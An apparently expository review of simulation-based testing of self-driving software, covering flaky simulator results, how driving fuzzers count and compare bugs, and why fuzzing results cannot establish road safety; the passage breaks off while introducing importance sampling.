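In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. They used 1,000 tests per combination, but only 100 for Transfuser because each run took 12 minutes. Each test had up to four checks: staying in lane, keeping clear of other cars, keeping clear of fixed objects and reaching the destination. The table shows how many tests passed a check in some runs and failed it in others.

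| Simulator and driving system | Time per run | Flaky tests, depending on the check |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, its built-in traffic controller | 1.5 minutes | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 5.6 minutes | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 12 minutes | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, its built-in driver | 2 minutes | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, its built-in driver alone on a one-lane road | 1 minute | 1% |

The range is wide, and the two BeamNG rows differ mainly in the scenario. Small differences in timing rarely matter on an empty lane, but they can determine whether the ego vehicle hits something when other cars and objects are present. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky.

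Osikowicz and colleagues found that 96 of their 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%) were flaky over ten runs, compared with over 31% in their earlier study, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025). Their definition is strict. A scenario is flaky if the number of violations of any type changes between runs, even if it always ends in a collision but sometimes in two. Collisions with other vehicles and driving much slower than the surrounding traffic varied most, while red-light and stop-sign violations hardly varied.

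In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the driving system and the scenarios were also simpler, so the simulator may not be the only reason. Huai and colleagues found a lot of variation in Apollo's light simulator. They took 658 collisions found by eight fuzzers and reran each scenario nine times. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) happened in all nine. Sorokin and colleagues, by contrast, saw no substantial flakiness in preliminary tests of their fairly simple scenarios.

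A collision that happens only sometimes can still reveal a bug. In one of Huai and colleagues' scenarios, Apollo sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and cut off a car waiting at a light. It avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, and the simulation broke down physically in only one, where the streets disappeared beneath the car. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed small differences in otherwise plausible drives. Discarding flaky tests would therefore lose real failures along with simulator errors.

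### What chance does to the search

If a scenario causes a collision with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a test causes a collision with probability *p* = 0.3 on each run, a single run misses the collision 70% of the time. Five runs find it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and it takes nine runs to pass 95%.

Running every scenario five times is still a poor way to look for new failures. Suppose one scenario in ten has a 30% chance of a collision and the others have none. A day of 576 single runs would include about 58 risky scenarios and find collisions in about 17. If the same day were spent running 115 scenarios five times each, it would include about 12 risky scenarios and find collisions in about 10. Amini and colleagues' results for Pylot fit this pattern. Running each test ten times found 66 tests in which the car came too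 close to another vehicle, while running each once found 19, so ten times the simulation found about 3.5 times as many failures.

Repeated runs matter more when the fuzzer is choosing what to mutate next. Suppose four variants of a scenario are equally dangerous. Each has an average closest distance of 3 metres, which varies from run to run on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the fuzzer runs each variant once, the lowest of the four measurements will be about 2 metres on average. The fuzzer keeps that variant as the most dangerous, but its low measurement was due to chance, and its expected distance on a second run is still 3 metres.

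Now suppose one variant really is more dangerous, with an average of 2.5 metres. If each variant is run once, this one gets the lowest score only about 39% of the time, which is not much better than the 25% expected from a random choice. Averaging four runs per variant raises this to about 55% but takes four times as much simulation time.

Chance also interferes with simplifying a failing test. Delta debugging removes parts of an input and checks whether the failure remains, to find the parts that matter. If a collision happens in 30% of runs, a single rerun without an irrelevant parked car will have no collision 70% of the time, and the tool will wrongly keep the car in the test.

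### Choosing which tests to repeat

Testers can save time by repeating only the tests that are likely to be flaky. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict flakiness from a scenario's settings and the scores of a single run. On three of their combinations, the classifiers reached F1-scores of 82% to 96% (F1 combines the share of flaky tests caught with the share of flagged tests that are flaky). A simpler method that compared two or more runs did worse.

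Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a setup before the main experiment by running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each. At five minutes a run, this takes about 25 hours.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, running the same tests in several simulators and trusting results more when the simulators agree. This also filters out failures that only one simulator produces, but each extra simulator means more test runs.

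### Replaying recorded messages

After a fuzzer finds a failure, developers need to reproduce it. DeFT, a tool by Huai and colleagues, does this without rerunning the simulation. It records the messages between Apollo's modules and replays them to the planner.

It is hard to work out which messages the planner used for each plan. Recording them inside the planner took about 50 milliseconds per plan, adding 23% to its response time, which could change how the car drives. DeFT instead records the messages from outside and reconstructs the planner's inputs afterwards. It considers only messages sent before the plan appeared, gives priority to the newest, and never picks one older than a message the planner had already used. It then runs the planner on the reconstructed input and checks whether the same plan comes out.

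DeFT reproduced 97% of plans exactly (224,888 of 231,463), while rerunning a scenario reproduced about 0.5%. It also reproduced the faulty plan behind all 658 collisions, every time. This took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the scenario until the collision happened again, depending on which fuzzer had found the scenario.

Replay can't reveal a new collision, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to a new plan. It also covers only failures that show up in the planner's output. A repaired planner passes the test if it no longer produces the old faulty plan, even if the new plan would lead to a different collision. Developers have to rerun the full simulation to check for new collisions, several times if the scenario is flaky.

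## How many different bugs do driving fuzzers find, and can the tools be compared?

A fuzzer produces a list of failing inputs, and one bug can account for thousands of them. Developers need to know how many different bugs the list contains so that they don't investigate the same one repeatedly, and researchers need this number to compare fuzzers. Ordinary fuzzers estimate it, not very accurately, from the program's state when it crashed, and driving fuzzers have less information to go on.

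### How testers count crashes

When a program crashes, a tool can record its call stack, the list of functions that had started but not finished. Stack hashing, which Manès and colleagues describe as one of the oldest and most common methods, turns the few most recent functions on the list into a short code and treats crashes with the same code as one bug. AFL instead uses coverage, counting a crash as unique if the run included a jump that no earlier crash included, or skipped a jump that every earlier crash included.

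*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how stack hashing can miscount bugs. Two functions, *f* and *g*, both call a faulty function, *format*, which damages a piece of text. The text then passes to *prepare* and on to *output*, where the program crashes. A tool that compares the last three functions correctly reports one bug, because both crashes share *output*, *prepare* and *format*. A tool that compares the last five reports two, because one crash includes *f* and the other *g*. A tool that compares only the last two would merge this bug with any other that sends damaged text to *prepare*.

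To measure such errors, Klees and colleagues used an independent definition of a bug, based on fixes. Two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if one fix stops both from crashing the program, provided that the fix doesn't combine several repairs. The researchers fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool for C++ programmers, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule had labelled unique. They then ran every input on 812 later versions of the program. Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the inputs.

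Stack hashing did better, producing 595 different codes for the nine bugs, but about 16% of the codes were shared by crashes from more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both had the same codes as crashes from other bugs, so a tester relying on stack hashing could have discarded the only evidence of that bug.

The errors also affect comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast, the modified version of AFL, found far more "unique" crashes in cxxfilt than AFL, a difference much too large to be chance. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and two equally good fuzzers would show a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.066).

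### A collision leaves no call stack

When a car hits something, every module of the driving system is usually running normally, so the modules' call stacks look the same as in a safe drive. Testers therefore have to group violations by what happened on the road.

One option is to treat two failures as the same bug if they happen close together in place and time. Yang and colleagues use limits of 30 metres and 10 seconds. This rule can count one bug many times. Suppose a car always cuts the corner at a certain left turn, and the fuzzer sends it there in 20 drives. Traffic and red lights make it arrive at different times, so the rule may count many of the 20 failures as distinct bugs. If the clock runs on from one drive to the next, it counts all 20 as distinct. The rule can also merge different bugs. If a car swerves into a parked van because it noticed a pedestrian late, and hits a nearby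 lamp post 8 seconds later because it has lost track of its position, the two collisions count as one bug.

Other tools compare more details of each violation, and scenoRITA reduces 5,617 violations to 1,146 this way. Sorting violations by hand usually gives much smaller numbers. Li and colleagues, for example, sorted AV-Fuzzer's 59 violations into five types based on the cars' paths and the likely flaw.

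Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, try to automate some of this judgement. They tested two small neural networks, each driving a car on a simulated two-lane highway alongside one other car controlled to cause a collision. They removed near-duplicate failures by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds in the last eight steps before impact, which left about 200 distinct failures for each network.

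They then described each failure as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, nothing happens for two steps, the other car brakes for two steps, collision". The distance between two sequences is the number of entries that have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. An algorithm linked each failure to its nearest neighbours and found about 12 closely connected groups for each network.

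This distance can be misleading. In the example, removing one of the two braking steps changes one entry, and so does replacing the cut-in with "nothing", although a car that brakes just after cutting in poses a different problem from one that was ahead all along. Humeniuk and colleagues adjusted the method to match about 100 scenarios that they had already sorted into seven groups, so the result depends partly on human judgement.

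Their results repeat the pattern from cxxfilt. In its second stage, the tool uses either a genetic algorithm or a random search to choose new starting positions, then replays the other car's manoeuvres from them. For one of the networks, the genetic algorithm led to 31% more failures than the random search but only slightly more groups of failures, and the difference in groups could be due to chance.

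### Two failures in nearly the same scenario

Violations in almost identical scenarios can have different causes. Cao and colleagues studied this with Bug2Scenario, which uses language models to write variations of failures found by DriveFuzz. They chose 30 of the 169 failing runs as seeds, oversampling rare types such as collisions.

For each seed, the tool describes the root cause, covering who was involved, how they interacted, what violation resulted, and which conditions a variation has to keep. In one seed, the ego vehicle hit another road user that was on its route. A language model given only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision" produced a variation in which the ego vehicle ran a red light, but when given the root-cause description, it produced one that led to the same kind of collision.

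Two doctoral students compared the variations with their seeds, using videos and recorded messages. Of 180 variations, 94 led to some violation, but the students confirmed the original cause in only 65. So for at least 29 of the 94, there was no clear evidence that the violation came from the same bug as in the seed.

| Result for 180 variations | With the root cause | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
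| Some violation occurred | 94 | 87 | not reported |
| Cause preserved | 65 | 53 | 0.104 |
| Cause at least partly preserved | 99 | 80 | 0.011 |

Whether the description of the cause helped therefore depends on how the partial cases are counted. It seems not to have helped for seeds that involved a collision, where the students confirmed the cause in 8 of 72 variations with the description and in 11 of 72 without it. The number of violation types in the seed mattered more. The variations preserved the cause 62.5% of the time when the seed had one type, but only 5.6% of the time when it had three.

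For nine seeds, none of the first variations preserved the cause. Cao and colleagues gave a language model the results so far and asked it to try again, for up to four more rounds. Three of the 132 further variations were confirmed, each for a different seed and none in the last two rounds.

According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), another tool, ROCAS, looks for the cause of a failure by rerunning the scenario many times with different software settings and physical conditions to narrow down which of them matter. Developers must be able to replay the scenario, which is difficult with flaky collisions.

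### What is one bug in a neural network?

In a driving system made of ordinary code, a fix can define a bug, as it does in cxxfilt. When SafePlanner's developers patched four of the causes they had identified in Apollo, the corresponding failures disappeared. Garcia and colleagues found their 499 bugs by looking for accepted fixes in the history of Apollo and Autoware. The count still depends on which reports are merged. They list 256 bugs for Autoware, but only 211 if reports with the same fix, cause, symptom and component count once. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and He, 2025), a larger study of the same two projects, analysed 1,331 fixes and found that many follow recurring patterns.

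A tester could apply the cxxfilt method to Apollo by running every violation on versions of the software from before and after each fix. But running AV-Fuzzer's 59 violations on one version for each of Garcia and colleagues' 243 Apollo bugs would take 14,337 drives, or about 36 days at AV-Fuzzer's average of 3.6 minutes a drive. Flaky collisions would need several drives per version.

Some failures can also be fixed in more than one way. DriveFuzz's bug 15, the bumper collision in Autoware, came from perception and planning together. Kim and colleagues list it as one bug, but a developer could prevent the collision by changing either module.

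An end-to-end network has no faulty line of code to change, so developers repair it by training it on more examples, which adjusts many of its weights at once. If a bug is whatever one repair removes, everything a round of training fixes counts as one bug, and a longer round with more varied examples would lower the bug count. When Zhong and colleagues retrained a network on 100 collisions, it avoided at least 75 of 100 similar ones. It isn't clear whether the avoided collisions count as one bug, several or 75. Klees and colleagues' definition works only if each fix is as small as possible, and there is no agreed way to find the smallest useful change to a network's training.

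This is a reason to count kinds of situations instead, as Humeniuk and colleagues do with their 12 groups, which they call failure modes. The count helps a developer choose which examples to add to the training data. It doesn't measure how many separate faults the network has, and a finer grouping rule would give a larger count for the same network.

### Five fuzzers on the same starting scenarios

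Each tool counts bugs differently, so the numbers in different papers are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues tried to solve this by giving five fuzzers the same driving systems, oracles, merging rule and time. They considered 12 published tools but kept only five that work with CARLA. AV-Fuzzer was originally written for another simulator, so they used a version from the ScenarioFuzz project.

They also gave the fuzzers the same starting scenarios. They used two CARLA maps: Town01, a small town with single-lane roads and T-junctions, and Town05, a larger one with multi-lane roads and crossroads. They generated two sets of 100 scenarios for each map, using the same method but different random choices. Every fuzzer ran for 10 hours on each set. Autoware ran only on the two Town01 sets because the Town05 map had an error, and its runs did not include the check for red lights.

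The table shows the average number of distinct violations per 10-hour run, rounded to whole numbers. The lowest and highest results across the starting sets are in brackets.

| Fuzzer | InterFuser (4 sets) | LMDrive (4 sets) | Autoware (2 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM-Fuzzer | 85 (54–119) | 54 (40–67) | 33 (30–36) |
| ScenarioFuzz | 73 (61–84) | 63 (59–68) | 36 (35–37) |
| DriveFuzz | 63 (57–69) | 55 (48–59) | 23 (20–26) |
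| AV-Fuzzer | 49 (32–64) | 49 (44–54) | 21 (18–23) |
| SAMOTA | 27 (25–28) | 35 (10–50) | 18 (15–20) |

Which tool finds more violations depends on the map. In tests of InterFuser, TM-Fuzzer found an average of 116 violations on Town05, almost twice DriveFuzz's 63, but on Town01 it found 54 and DriveFuzz again found 63. Yang and colleagues explain that TM-Fuzzer places cars around the ego vehicle during the drive, and that multi-lane roads give it more room to create overtaking and lane changes.

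Results also changed when the map stayed the same. With LMDrive on Town05, SAMOTA found 10 violations from one set of starting scenarios and 50 from the other. With InterFuser on the same map, ScenarioFuzz beat DriveFuzz by 70 to 62 on one set and lost by 61 to 64 on the other. With Autoware, TM-Fuzzer beat ScenarioFuzz by 36 to 35 and then lost by 30 to 37. (The paper's text gives ScenarioFuzz 39 in the last case, but its table and average use 37.)

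Ordinary fuzzers are just as sensitive to their seeds. When Klees and colleagues started from an empty file, AFLFast found 1,239 crashes in a program called nm, and AFL found 448. When they started from a small valid file, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23.

The ranking can also depend on when the experiment stops. After five hours with InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz led TM-Fuzzer by 61 to 58.5, but after ten hours TM-Fuzzer led by 85 to 73. In one of Klees and colleagues' experiments, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but AFL was ahead after 24.

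### What a single run can show

Yang and colleagues say SAMOTA went from 10 violations to 50 because its search algorithm depends heavily on where it starts. This is plausible, but their experiment can't rule out luck. The fuzzers made 50 runs of 10 hours each, which matches the roughly 500 hours the researchers report, so each fuzzer ran once on each set with each driving system. SAMOTA makes random choices and CARLA doesn't repeat exactly, so a second run on the first set might have found 10 violations again, or 40.

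Klees and colleagues show that single runs can be misleading. On nm, one run of AFL found about 1,200 crashes and one run of AFLFast about 800, but over 30 runs AFLFast typically found almost three times as many as AFL.

One experiment in the study resembles a repeat. To test stricter oracles, Yang and colleagues ran TM-Fuzzer on InterFuser in Town01 for another 10 hours. The original oracles flagged 36 violations, compared with 54 in each of the two earlier runs. The paper doesn't specify which starting scenarios the new run used. The count of 36 includes only collisions, lane invasions and stuck cars, but these made up 95 of 100 violations that the researchers sampled from TM-Fuzzer's tests of InterFuser, so the missing types probably explain little of the gap.

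Yang and colleagues also did no statistical tests, but their tables support some rough conclusions. Across ten combinations of driving system and starting set, ScenarioFuzz found more violations than SAMOTA in all ten, more than DriveFuzz and AV-Fuzzer in nine each, and more than TM-Fuzzer in six. If two fuzzers were equally good, a given one would win at least nine of ten comparisons only about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the driving systems shared starting sets and because ScenarioFuzz stood out only after the results were known. ScenarioFuzz still probably finds more violations than SAMOTA, AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz under these conditions, but it is unclear whether it is better than TM-Fuzzer.

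Running each combination ten times would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months on one machine. Humeniuk and colleagues repeated each of their experiments at least ten times, which was feasible because they used a simple two-dimensional simulator with two cars.

### What the violations were

A tool that finds more violations doesn't necessarily find more serious ones. With InterFuser, 689 of the 1,186 violations were lane invasions, many of them at junctions where the car didn't steer sharply enough. Lane invasions made up 70% of DriveFuzz's total but 44% of TM-Fuzzer's. Without them, TM-Fuzzer's average falls from 85 to 48 and DriveFuzz's from 63 to 19, so TM-Fuzzer goes from finding about a third more violations than DriveFuzz to finding about two and a half times as many.

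Some of the remaining violations weren't the ego vehicle's fault. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that the ego vehicle hadn't caused 12 of the 34 collisions, and that one of the 17 stuck cars was waiting behind an illegally stopped vehicle. They accepted all 44 lane invasions as violations. When they tested their stricter oracles, however, they dismissed any lane invasion that lasted less than five seconds, so 12 of 14 counted as false alarms. The share of false alarms was 13% in the sample and 61% in the new run, mostly because they had changed the definition of a lane invasion.

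Yang and colleagues recommend map coverage as a second measure, but it matches the number of violations less closely on a single map than in their averages. With InterFuser on Town01, TM-Fuzzer covered 97% of the points and found 54 violations, while ScenarioFuzz covered 95% and found 81. With LMDrive on Town05, DriveFuzz covered less of the map than any other fuzzer (15%) but found more violations than AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA. Map coverage is probably most useful for spotting a search that got stuck, such as SAMOTA's with InterFuser on Town05, which covered only 3% of the map.

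### Would a random search have done as well?

The comparison by Yang and colleagues doesn't include a random search, so it can't show whether any of the five tools is better than mutating scenarios at random. Adding one would have taken another 100 hours. This baseline matters because SAMOTA was only slightly ahead of random search when Cheng and colleagues tested it on Apollo, and LawBreaker was only slightly ahead in its developers' own tests.

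In 2023, Haq and colleagues introduced MORLOT, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to change the weather and the movements of another car and a pedestrian while the ego vehicle drives. They reported that it found more types of violation than random changes did. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using the same driving system, Transfuser, on the same three routes. They ran each method 20 times for four hours on each route and did not reproduce MORLOT's advantage.

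While reading the code, they found an initially undocumented setting that, by default, made the random method detect collisions only from the measured distance between objects. CARLA's collision sensor often fired while that distance was still slightly above zero, so the random method got no credit for the collision. MORLOT didn't have this problem. The table shows the average number of violations per run when the random method used only distances and when it could also use the sensors.

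| Route | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Left turn | 16.4 | 5.5 | 15.4 |
| Right turn | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

With the sensors on, the random method did as well as MORLOT, and the small differences in the number of violation types found could be chance. Giamattei and colleagues concluded that the learning had probably not helped because MORLOT pursued six goals at once, which gave it conflicting feedback, and because its algorithm had to round continuous measurements such as speed into coarse steps. They built a version with a single goal and a neural network, and it clearly beat the random method in most of their tests. Reinforcement learning can therefore help, but the difference in the original experiment came from collision detection.

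Poor comparisons are also common in fuzzing research outside driving. All 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed had some flaw in their experiments, and 17 didn't mention how many runs they had made. The problems continued after Klees and colleagues published guidelines. *SoK* (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many still ignored existing advice on statistics. It also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and couldn't fully confirm them.

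### Planting known faults

Ordinary fuzzing can avoid the counting problem by planting artificial faults. Görz and colleagues knew where each of their 141,278 faults was, so they didn't have to guess which crashes came from the same one. Because the faults are numerous and spread throughout the code, developers also can't easily tune a fuzzer to find them.

None of the driving comparisons above has an equivalent, and the main obstacle is that driving tests run slowly. Görz and colleagues saved time by testing many faults together in one program, but comparing four fuzzers still took about 16 years of processor time. At DriveFuzz's average of 150 seconds a drive, running one drive for each of the 141,278 faults would take about 245 days.

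Testers could instead plant a few hundred faults in the planning module. They would have to choose the faults carefully, because many small changes to a planner would move the car only a few centimetres and cause no violation. For an end-to-end network, they would first have to decide what counts as an artificial fault.

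## What do the failures found say about safety on the road?

In software security, it hardly matters how often ordinary users would run into a bug. *CAROL* (2026), a method for sharing computing time among several fuzzers, assumes an attacker who gives one malicious file to a program that reads images, documents or 3D models. The attacker can try any number of files beforehand and needs only one that works. The researchers therefore count each defect once, however many inputs trigger it.

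Driving fuzzers count bugs the same way. But most road users are not attackers, so the danger of a bug depends partly on how often normal traffic triggers it.

### Once in ten thousand kilometres or once in a billion

Suppose a fuzzer finds two bugs in a driving system. The first causes a collision once in 10,000 km of ordinary driving, and the second once in a billion km. Each appears in the results as one bug.

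Waymo's robotaxis had covered about 437 million km without a human driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). Over that distance, the first bug would cause about 43,700 collisions and the second would probably cause none.

The number of violations a fuzzer finds can't be used to tell the difference either, because the fuzzer chooses the traffic. If its danger score is higher for cars that cut in at the last moment, it will produce hundreds of such scenarios, whether or not people often drive that way. About 17% of the DriveFuzz runs that Cao and colleagues recorded triggered an oracle, but this doesn't mean that Autoware would break a rule on 17% of ordinary drives.

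A developer can still use the results, since fixing either bug makes the car safer. But the results don't show which one to fix first, or whether the car is safe enough to release.

### When someone chooses the traffic

The software view does hold when someone arranges a dangerous situation on purpose. Kim and colleagues designed DriveFuzz with such an attacker in mind. The attacker can move objects and vehicles near the car or lure it to a particular place, but can't break into the car's computer or send it false sensor signals.

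Kim and colleagues judged that an attacker could reliably exploit 28 of the 30 bugs they had found in Autoware and Behavior Agent. Eleven of the bugs involve an object, a vehicle or a pedestrian. For ten of these, the attacker has to control only one property, such as where the object stands. The eleventh needs an object less than about 50 cm tall near the car's path. The other 19 bugs depend on the location. An attacker could exploit two of them by sending the passenger a map link to a destination that the car can't reach properly. The two bugs they considered hard to exploit occur only at specific locations on the map.

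The risk from Bug 15, the bumper collision in Autoware, depends heavily on whether someone is trying to cause it. Kim and colleagues point out that its 66 cm window is about a third of the width of a mid-sized car, so someone who knows about the bug can easily put an object there. The collision would rarely happen by chance. If an object stood somewhere along a 20-metre stretch on one turn in 1,000, with every position equally likely, it would be in the 66 cm window on about one turn in 30,000.

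Four of the eleven bugs are less worrying because they give an attacker little extra power. The attacker only has to have a vehicle approach the ego vehicle from behind or from the side, and someone willing to ram a car could do the same to a human driver. The cardboard boxes that PlanFuzz uses to stop Apollo are a better example of a real weakness, since a human driver would drive past them.

Attacks on the road are also harder to repeat than attacks on software. An attacker can easily copy one malicious file to millions of computers, but a box beside the road affects only the cars that pass it.

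### What a clean record shows

A test that finds no failures can put a limit on the failure rate, provided the tester drew the scenarios at random from real traffic. If each scenario has a chance *p* of ending in a failure, the chance that *n* of them all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1% of scenarios, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is about 5%. A tester who sees 300 passes in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than 1% of scenarios. More generally, after *n* passes in a row, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

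At DriveFuzz's speed, one simulator completes 576 drives a day. If those drives were random samples of real traffic and none failed, the failure rate would be below 3/576, or about one in 190 drives. If each drive covered 1 km, showing that failures happen less than once in a billion kilometres would take 3 billion drives without a failure, or about 14,000 years on one simulator.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for real roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

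That distance is only a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at that rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them.

Waymo has since driven 271 million miles, close to the 275 million, but only after putting the cars on the road. Less serious events are much easier to measure because they are more common. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 collisions per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars therefore had about 64 collisions, enough to estimate their rate to within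 about 25% by Kalra and Paddock's method.

The 3/*n* rule gives no limit on the failure rate when a fuzzer chooses the runs, because it assumes that a dangerous situation is as common in the test as on the road and that one run doesn't influence the next. A fuzzer breaks both assumptions. It may make some dangers a thousand times more common than they are in traffic and leave others out completely. Even a million clean runs of scenoRITA wouldn't test how the car reacts to someone lying on the road, because the tool never generates such a person.

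### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found yet

Ordinary software fuzzing has a similar problem. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme specified neither how long to fuzz nor how much risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided from experience when to stop.

Böhme proposed borrowing a method from ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how many they have missed. In the software version, each test input is an insect, and each branch of code it runs is a species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reach something new is

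*f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of branches that exactly one input has reached. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 20 branches have been reached only once. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also counts as something new, so the chance of finding a bug, called the residual risk, should be no higher than this.

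The estimate assumes that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs in the same way, but each new seed changes which inputs a coverage-guided fuzzer generates next. In the worked example with "bad!", a mutation of "badz" can produce the failing input, but a mutation of "zzzz" can't. In *STADS* (2018), which introduced the method, the resulting bias was obvious during the first 48 hours of an AFL run and shrank as discoveries became rarer.

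Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzing without feedback substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer uses feedback. An engineer who relied on them might stop a fuzzer that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

The Good-Turing estimate can also fail when one unusual input reaches hundreds of new branches at once, since reaching the first leads to the rest. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth input raises the number of branches seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability. Their method instead counts the inputs that reached at least one branch seen only once. There were three, so the estimate is 3%.

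On eight programs fuzzed without feedback, the new method's typical error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. With feedback, one existing method's estimates were about 2,600 times too low on average, and the new method's were about 33 times too high.

Methods for estimating residual risk in software fuzzing don't carry over directly to driving tests, partly because residual risk is the chance that a particular fuzzer's next input will reveal a new bug. For software, Böhme can interpret this as the risk from an attacker with a similarly powerful fuzzer. But pedestrians and drivers don't choose their movements the way a driving fuzzer does, so the number doesn't describe the risk on the road.

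Second, code branches are a poor choice of species. An estimate based on newly covered code would have fallen towards zero once Autoware's coverage levelled off, even though the car kept committing violations. Testers could count types of collision instead, but the estimate would still depend on the tool, since the two-stage search found more types than AV-Fuzzer on the same road.

Third, driving fuzzers run far fewer tests. Even a perfect estimate for a few hundred runs couldn't reveal dangers that occur once in a million drives.

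Flaky tests are a smaller obstacle. Böhme notes that statistical methods can handle them as long as repeated runs are independent and the chance of each result stays the same.

### Does passing hard tests mean passing easy ones?

A car that handles the hardest situations may still fail in easier ones, so testers also need to know how common each situation is. Engineers can judge a bridge by testing it at a few critical points. Böhme cites a 1992 argument by Rushby that this works because physical structures behave continuously, while software can behave very differently on two similar inputs.

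A car moves smoothly, but its driving software can suddenly switch from one decision to another. In bug 15, Autoware hits an object 15 metres away but avoids one at 14 or 16 metres.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, identify two assumptions that most test methods make without checking:

- **Rationality.** A system that passes a hard test also passes easier versions of it.
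- **Determinacy.** A system that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point can also complete it from any point along the way. For example, if a car successfully overtakes a lorry, it should also succeed in a test that starts halfway through the same overtaking manoeuvre.

They tested eight openly available driving systems, and most had neither property. Passing a hard test is therefore weak evidence that a system would pass easier ones, at least for the systems tested.

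Li and colleagues also propose judging test methods by two criteria. A method is effective if it finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively, and valid if its results reflect how the system really performs. An invalid method may reject good systems, for instance by making another car cut in so late that no vehicle could brake in time. It may also accept bad ones, for instance by keeping a traffic light green until the car has gone through, so that even a reckless car passes the test.

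Their solution is to set an upper and a lower limit on difficulty. The hardest tests must leave the car at least one safe option, given how fast it can brake and accelerate, and even the easiest must force it to change its behaviour. They argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios don't meet the first condition.

The framework makes individual results fairer, but it doesn't measure how common each situation is. It also assumes that all other road users obey the traffic rules and that there are no temporary construction sites, so a car could pass every test and still be unsafe around reckless drivers or roadworks. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods can't provide strong enough guarantees, and they recommend designing future driving systems to be rational and determinate.

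### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods that AV-Fuzzer's developers compared their tool with, also searches for failures but takes into account how likely each one is. The tester supplies a model of how likely other road users are to take each action. A reinforcement learning program then chooses their actions step by step. It earns a reward if the run ends in a failure and loses points for each unlikely action.

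Suppose the car ahead can do one of three things in each second: keep its speed (probability 0.9), brake gently (0.09) or brake hard (0.01). The search finds two ten-second sequences that end in a collision. In one, the car brakes gently twice and otherwise keeps its speed. In the other, it brakes hard twice. Their probabilities are

0.09² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.0035

0.01² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.00004

The first sequence is 81 times as likely, so the program gets a higher reward for it. An ordinary danger score might rank the second higher, because hard braking brings the cars closer together sooner. In practice, the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which ranks the sequences the same way.

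A developer can use the result to decide which failure to worry about first, but it isn't a failure rate. A thousand different sequences that are each somewhat less likely could together cause far more collisions than the most likely one. The ranking also depends on how accurate the probabilities the tester supplied are, and the search, like any other, can get stuck and miss the most likely failure.

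### Correcting for how often a scenario occurs

Importance sampling does produce a failure rate. The tester runs difficult scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this. The estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × sum of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all *n* runs

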